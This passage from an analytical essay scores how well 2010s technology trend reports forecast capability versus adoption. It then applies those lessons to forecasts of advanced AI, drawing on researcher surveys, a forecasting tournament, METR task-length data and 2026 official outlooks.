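**Assuming people would adopt whatever became possible.** Of the 27 failures, 14 are adoption numbers, and in all 14 the forecasters expected people to take up a technology sooner than they did. The World Economic Forum wrote that falling prices made it "economically feasible to connect literally anything to the internet", and a few lines later that "All things will be smart and connected". It did not consider why people would want an object such as a chair online. MGI made the same error when it valued the automation of knowledge work, and the WEF made it again when it reported Frey and Osborne's estimate.

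The WEF used the phrase "tipping point" and removed "never" answers, which made its timeline look more certain than its respondents were. The forecasts may also have been less accurate because the respondents came from the information technology sector, and the survey asked them about liver transplants, tax collection and censuses. Lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation, since they were also wrong about smartphones and data storage.

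The World Economic Forum's press release made the results sound more certain by describing the printed-liver transplant as likely by 2024. That year was the average of the dates people gave, so many of them expected it later.

Victoria Espinel, who chaired the WEF's council, also headed BSA, a software trade association. BSA (2016) promoted the survey report in the week of the Davos meeting and quoted her statement that software "has the potential to drastically change our lives". MGI belongs to a consultancy whose clients pay for advice on technology. People in these positions have reasons to describe change as large and imminent.

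The count gives only weak support to the idea that interests caused the errors. If they did, the publishers with something to sell should have done worse than governments:

| Publisher | Claims that held | Claims scored |
|---|---|---|
| NIC | 10 | 20 |
| EU institute | 4 | 7 |
| MGI | 4 | 9 |
| WEF | 2 | 22 |

MGI did about as well as the NIC, with more precise claims. The WEF did far worse, but its method could explain that as well as its interests could, because it was the only publisher that asked hundreds of people to estimate when thresholds would be reached. Interests probably influenced the choice of subject more than the accuracy of the predictions. Every item in the WEF's survey was a change that software would bring about.

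Reports that agree are not independent pieces of evidence, because the publishers read each other's work and consulted some of the same people. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who was vice-chair of the WEF's council, had also advised MGI on its 2013 study, according to Business Standard's *The $33-trn tech payoff* (2013), a reprinted *New York Times* article. The 32 reports in the Army's 2016 synthesis came from only 25 organisations, with four from Deloitte and three from NATO.

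Figures also changed when other reports repeated them. Citing Frey and Osborne's estimate, the U.S. Army wrote that machines "could eliminate 47% of jobs across every economic sector", which leaves out that the estimate was for the United States and turns a total into a figure for each sector. MGI estimated $230–550 billion a year for 3D printing in 2025. The Army's summary gave this as "over $500 billion", without the lower figure or the date.

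Some of the borrowed figures in the 2016 synthesis contradict each other. World energy demand grows by 35 per cent over thirty years in one passage and doubles by 2045 in another. Similarly, one passage states that 60 per cent of people should have broadband by 2030, while another states that 50 per cent will have internet access by then. The 50 per cent figure came from the EU's 2015 trend report and was already a poor forecast, since the world was only a few years from that share.

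Misreporting a forecast can also make the forecasters look worse than they were. The U.S. Army wrote in 2017 that AI researchers had expected a computer to need about twelve years to beat a human master at Go, and that one had done so a year later. But the question in Katja Grace's 2016 survey was about a program that had practised on only as many games as a human player has, while AlphaGo had played millions.

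Three publishers were also too optimistic about the free flow of information. The EU's institute described the internet in 2012 as a growing area of free expression. The World Economic Forum noted in 2015 that governments were restricting it, but judged from recent history that "it is hard to effectively restrict information flows". A year later the U.S. Army expected governments to find it "increasingly difficult to control the political narrative". The three publishers may have copied each other or shared the optimism of the time, and either would make their agreement weak evidence for the forecast.

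**Wording that cannot fail.** Only five of the 67 claims are too vague to score, but this understates how common vague claims were in the reports, because sentences that could be checked were more likely to get into the tables. A publisher can also protect itself by covering everything. The World Economic Forum answered the 2014 complaint about what Davos had missed by saying that it did not make predictions, but that it had "featured all the points" the critic raised. This is unsurprising for a meeting with nearly three hundred sessions.

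When a forecast is worded vaguely, no one can tell whether it was wrong. The Army chose its 32 sources partly for their "track record of producing high-quality trend analysis", but did not describe any check of whether their earlier forecasts had come true.

The EU institute's 2019 list of causes of forecasting error includes linear thinking and excessive hope but leaves out copying and survey design. It covers individual forecasters' errors in thinking, whereas several of the errors discussed here arose from interactions between forecasters.

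### Comparison with older forecasts

Of the 58 claims, 34 per cent held up, almost the same as Bryce's 35 per cent for older forecasts and close to its 37 per cent for older forecasts about technology. The match is mostly a coincidence. The claims are not a random or independent sample, and even if they were, they would only narrow the true success rate to between about 24 and 47 per cent.

The rules for counting a success also differ. The 30 per cent margin that Mullins used would turn at least three of the twenty successes into failures, because the events came too soon. Battery prices reached the level MGI forecast for 2025 around 2019, but the rule allows nothing before 2021. Half the world's people were online about six years before the EU institute's window would have opened. The robotic pharmacist was in use before the survey. Counting these three as failures would lower the success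 rate to 17 of 58, or 29 per cent.

Under the same rule, the WEF's thresholds would remain open until 2028, three years after their target date. One or two might still be met. About 74 per cent of people were online in 2025, and if that share keeps rising by two or three points a year, it will pass the survey's 80 per cent threshold for a digital presence before then.

The two sets of predictions were also selected differently. Bryce's analysts tried to extract every usable forecast from each document, while the 67 claims were chosen from the more important and checkable ones. Judgement affected both counts. By Mullins's own grading, 41 per cent of Bryce's verified forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation, and only 22 per cent needed none.

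Comparing the reports with earlier forecasts is more useful within each type of claim than across all claims. Claims that gave an amount, of cost, quantity or adoption, held in 4 of 23 cases (17 per cent), close to the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found for technology forecasts more than ten years ahead. Capability claims came at least partly true in 13 of 17 cases (76 per cent). This is close to the result in Kott and Perconti's study, where Army scientists rated 81 per cent of the capability claims at least half true, but without the easy claims the reports' figure would be 7 of 11. Judging from these small samples, the trend reports of the 2010s were about as accurate as earlier forecasts of the same types, and there is no sign that their writers had become better at predicting when things would happen.

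## What the record implies for forecasting advanced AI

About three in four capability claims in the trend reports came at least partly true, but only one in eight claims about economic and social effects held. Some forecasters of advanced AI conclude that the reports exaggerated disruption, so dramatic predictions about AI should be given less weight. Others conclude that excessive caution has been the worse mistake, because the same reports failed to predict what AI would be able to do or predicted it would take decades longer than it did.

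### The case for discounting

The strongest current argument for discounting comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread much as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, on the World Bank's website, divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early users try new things with the products, such as making simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations adapt their habits and rules.

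A better model speeds up only the start of this process. Firms still have to redesign jobs, regulators have to approve uses, and somebody has to accept liability for mistakes. American factories could buy electric motors from the 1880s, but their productivity rose strongly only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around many small motors instead of one steam engine driving a central shaft. Narayanan also stresses the gap between a model and a useful product. A model that gets nine exam questions in ten right looks impressive, but few people would let it book their flights if it got one booking in ten wrong.

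"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, counts electricity as a normal technology even though it eventually changed almost everything. Their claim is about how fast AI will be adopted, so rapid progress in the models does not refute it. The trend reports support the claim, because all fourteen adoption forecasts that could be scored predicted adoption too early.

Recent figures on business use also fit. According to the British government foresight study *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026), about one firm in four uses AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms do. If the adopting firms were average in size, fewer than one worker in twelve would be using AI through an employer. The real share is probably higher, because large firms adopt AI more often.

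The weakest step in the argument is from "gradual" to "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not put AI in the same class as earlier technologies. Weak early systems would have small effects whether or not later ones turned out to be exceptional, so the slow start is poor evidence about what much stronger systems will do.

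Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction about capability that can now be tested. They wrote in a 2025 essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not quite acting against one's interests, so the prediction has not clearly failed, but it looks less likely to hold than it did.

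### What AI researchers expected

The trend reports were often too cautious about AI. The NIC mentioned AI once in 2012, MGI later moved its estimate of when machines would understand language thirty years earlier, and the EU institute's reviewer dismissed machine translation just as it was becoming good. But these writers were generalists, so surveys of AI researchers are a fairer test, because the respondents knew the field and gave probabilities.

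Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has run three such surveys with colleagues, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the last, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year, even if the laboratory chose not to.

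The 2016 dates in the table come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace and four colleagues.

| Milestone | Survey | Even odds by | What has happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Robots were still slower at the end of 2025 | Too early |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2016 | 2024 | Reached by about 2023 | About right |
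| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Reached by 2023 | Too late |
| Match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | About 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper | Too late |
| Build a payment website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 | Coding agents can do this | About right |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | No robot can | Not yet due |

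The largest forecasting error was on the Putnam math competition, where AI matched the best students about 25 years before the date by which forecasters had given it a 50% chance. AI also wrote school essays earlier than forecast, but only by about three years.

One early arrival could be luck, since a 50% chance by 2050 includes some chance of arrival by 2025. Mathematics may also be a special case. Much of the progress came from training models to reason step by step on problems whose answers a computer can check, and mathematics suits that method unusually well. The researchers were too optimistic about laundry.

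The respondents also named the occupation they thought machines would take over last. The most common answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 mentions, ahead of science and health care. AI researchers evidently expected their own kind of work to be automated last, but programming was among the first to change.

The survey respondents' forecasts for AI in general barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then changed sharply. In 2016 they gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In 2022 that year was 2060, and in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047.

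Even that date depends a lot on wording. Respondents who named a year for each probability gave even odds within 17 years, while those who named a probability for each year gave even odds within 34. When respondents were asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain this gap of about 70 years, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. They suggest that people answering about occupations may have been thinking of when employers would use the machines, although the question told them not to. If so, part of the gap reflects an expectation that adoption would be slow.

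### A tournament and its scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, held a tournament on long-term risks to humanity. The 169 participants included experts on AI, climate, disease and nuclear war, as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers gave them incentives for both accuracy and persuasive argument. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions could be scored, including four on AI's results on difficult tests.

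The table shows the chance each group had given to the outcome that occurred, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
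| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. On that question, the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts did better on all four questions, but they also thought all four outcomes were unlikely.

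The same people were much too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times as much.

The errors probably come from what the questions measured, since general optimism or pessimism about technology can't explain both. One laboratory with one good model can set a record on a mathematics test, whereas cheap hydrogen needs companies to finance, build and run plants. Similarly, the trend reports' predictions about what technology would be able to do came true more reliably than their predictions about its use.

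The tournament provides weaker evidence than the large gaps suggest, because its four AI questions are closely related. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Those formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but did not clearly beat the trend formula.

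The Forecasting Research Institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found no correlation between participants' accuracy scores and their estimates of risk by 2100. A good record on questions about 2024 therefore doesn't settle the argument about advanced AI. One question that will help will be resolved in 2030, when the organisers check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

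### Capabilities and effects in December 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science, this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It increased 180-fold, doubling roughly every three months.

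Official forecasts had assumed much slower growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a doubling time of seven months. At that pace, task length would have reached only about 40 minutes by February 2026. The 12-hour figure allows the model to fail half the time, the tasks are tidier than real work, and the estimate is rough at the top end because few of the tasks are very long. But no plausible correction for these weaknesses would bring 12 hours down to 40 minutes.

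The economic effects are much harder to find. The Government Office for Science cites productivity gains of up to 56 per cent on particular tasks, but is uncertain whether or when they will appear across whole firms or economies. Hiring has slowed more for entry-level jobs and for jobs more exposed to AI, though there is little firm evidence that AI is the cause.

Someone who discounted every claim about AI by the same amount in 2022 would have been about right on jobs but badly wrong on mathematics.

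### Two chances to multiply

A forecast of impact combines two forecasts, one about whether the technology will work and one about whether people will use it if it does:

P(impact) = P(capability) × P(adoption, given the capability)

Suppose Ana and Ben each estimate the chance that software will settle most insurance claims in their country by some date. Ana doubts the software will work but expects insurers to buy it if it does. Ben expects it to work but thinks insurers will be slow to adopt it. When the date arrives, the software works, but insurers still use people.

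| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the software can do the work | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that insurers use it for most claims, if it can | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that software settles most claims | 24% | 14% |
| Brier score for the last forecast alone | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Brier score for capability | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Brier score for adoption | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Ana's two estimates differ from Ben's by 40 and 60 percentage points, but their final forecasts differ by only 10 because Ana's errors partly cancel out. Anyone who scored only the final forecasts would think both had done well.

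Ana could also learn the wrong lesson from a reviewer who says that 24 per cent was too high and recommends more scepticism about AI. She might get to 14 per cent by cutting the chance of capability from 30 to 17.5 per cent. That would correct the final forecast, but the chance of capability, already her worst assumption, would be even less accurate. A reader could make a similar mistake by noticing that MGI's estimate for knowledge work was far too high and concluding that MGI had expected too much of the software.

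Nobody can score an adoption forecast if the capability never arrives, so it may take many forecasts to find out who judges adoption well. The formula also needs to account for the arrival date, because employers have less time to adopt a capability that arrives later. Suppose a capability has a 40 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 and a 30 per cent chance of arriving in 2029. Employers have a 50 per cent chance of adopting it by 2030 if it arrives in 2027, but only a 10 per cent chance if it arrives in 2029. The chance of impact by 2030 is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 23 per cent. MGI's forecast for 2025 left out this step.

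According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release. Diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, installation and training. A forecaster should therefore use different adoption estimates for programmers and hospitals, even if the same model serves both.

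AI can have some effects with hardly any adoption. The Government Office for Science cites Anthropic's 2025 report of a Chinese cyber-espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. An attacker only needs to obtain such a model, whether or not most firms have adopted it. Forecasts of such risks therefore depend almost entirely on how likely AI is to become capable enough, and the slow spread of AI through ordinary business offers little reassurance.

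### Where earlier technologies may mislead

AI can help researchers build better AI, whereas a better solar panel does not help anyone design the next one. If each generation of models shortens the work on the next, progress could speed up in a way that it never did for the technologies in the trend reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives mixed evidence on this. Agents beat people at two-hour research tasks but did worse at eight-hour ones. Forecasters specialising in AI gave a median 20 per cent chance that as much progress as occurred from 2018 to 2024 would one day occur within two years. Superforecasters gave 8 per cent, and estimates rose to 18 per cent on the assumption that AI would outperform people on month-long research projects.

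METR's task lengths doubled about every three months between March 2024 and February 2026, rather than every seven, which suggests faster progress. AI's own contribution to research may not be the cause, since AI companies' spending on computing power also grew. The faster doubling is still evidence against the idea that progress was about to level off.

Small differences in the strength of this feedback have very large effects on dates. Suppose the length of task that AI can do doubles in *d* months, and each later doubling takes a fraction *r* less time than the one before. The total time for all future doublings is then finite:

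d + d(1 − r) + d(1 − r)² + … = d/r

With *d* at seven months and *r* at 10 per cent, the series takes 70 months, or just under six years. With *r* at 3 per cent it takes more than nineteen years, and with no speed-up it never ends. Real limits on chips, electricity and experiments would interrupt any such series, so the formula shows only how sensitive the forecast is to *r*. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) used a similar calculation to estimate when AI would match people at most mental work. Their answer was 2027 if each doubling came 30 per cent faster than the last, 2034 if it came 3 per cent faster, and 2037 with no acceleration. They used 10 per cent for their fastest scenario and called it "relatively arbitrary".

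Adoption may also be quicker than history suggests, because AI reaches people through devices they already own. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release and about 800 million by October 2025. The Government Office for Science calculates that this growth was more than four times as fast as the growth in mobile phone subscriptions after they passed 100 million. Phone companies had to build masts and sell handsets, which were already in place when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

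But having an account is a weak form of adoption. In an experiment with tools from early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up, but it made them 19 per cent slower on complex tasks. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the result shows that use can spread well before it produces gains. Firms may also need time to learn which work to hand over.

That delay could shrink if AI systems become able to do a whole remote job. A firm has to reorganise work around a new tool, but a system that reads its email, does its tasks and asks for help might fit into the existing organisation much as a new contractor does. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with factory motors would then be less apt. Distrust and the law would still slow adoption. The Government Office for Science cites a study in which 90 per cent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human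 expert, even when the AI's advice was rated higher.

### What the official outlooks commit to

In 2026, the OECD, Bengio's group and the British government published outlooks for AI in 2030. All three could learn from the record of the 2010s, and none gave odds for its scenarios.

| Outlook | Scenarios for 2030 | Odds | Other dates and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD (February) | Four, from stalled to accelerating progress | None | 2027, 2034 and 2037, as illustrations |
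| International AI Safety Report (February) | The OECD's four | None | Several, mostly from other people's studies |
| Government Office for Science (June) | Five | None, as "outside the scope" | Few of its own |

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists, whose expectations mostly matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues at its present rate. All of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The interviews would have been more useful if Hobbs and colleagues had asked each specialist to divide 100 points among the four scenarios and published the averages. A forecast from nine people would be rough, but readers could score it in 2030.

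Two of the scenarios have already proved too low on the measure used to illustrate them, the length of software task that AI can do. In the stalled scenario, that length doubles once more and then stops growing. The starting point was OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, which Hobbs and colleagues put at 137 minutes in a table and 217 minutes in the text, probably a slip for 2 hours 17 minutes. Doubling 137 minutes gives about four and a half hours, and the accelerating scenario gives about four hours for February 2026. METR's figure for that month, when the OECD published the paper, was 12 hours. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level than the scenario allowed.

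Bengio's group included some numbers that readers can check. One is a panel's forecast of a 50 per cent chance that, by 2030, AI will solve 75 per cent of the problems in part of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. Another is the possible growth by 2030 in the computing power used to train the largest models, given as 125-fold in the summary and roughly 3,000-fold in the main text. The main text's growth rate of about five times a year gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so the two figures probably start from different years. The EU institute made a similar mistake in 2012 with its two forecasts for internet access.

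Of the three studies, the British one, by the Government Office for Science, best separates the parts of a forecast. It treats capability, adoption and job losses as different uncertainties. The office had counted job losses as part of adoption in the previous edition, and split them off to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what happens to employment. MGI's 2013 calculation would have been much clearer with the same division.

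The study gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, but it still makes judgements about likelihood. It replaced an earlier scenario called "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn", on the grounds that AI was "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, though it remains limited at producing new insights. No scenario has slower progress, so the study in effect makes a confident forecast about coding without giving a probability.

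Individual researchers are more willing to give numbers. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI will improve itself past every human expert before 2029. Readers will know in just over two years whether that has happened. Erdil, who expects a longer wait than many colleagues, gave a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work.
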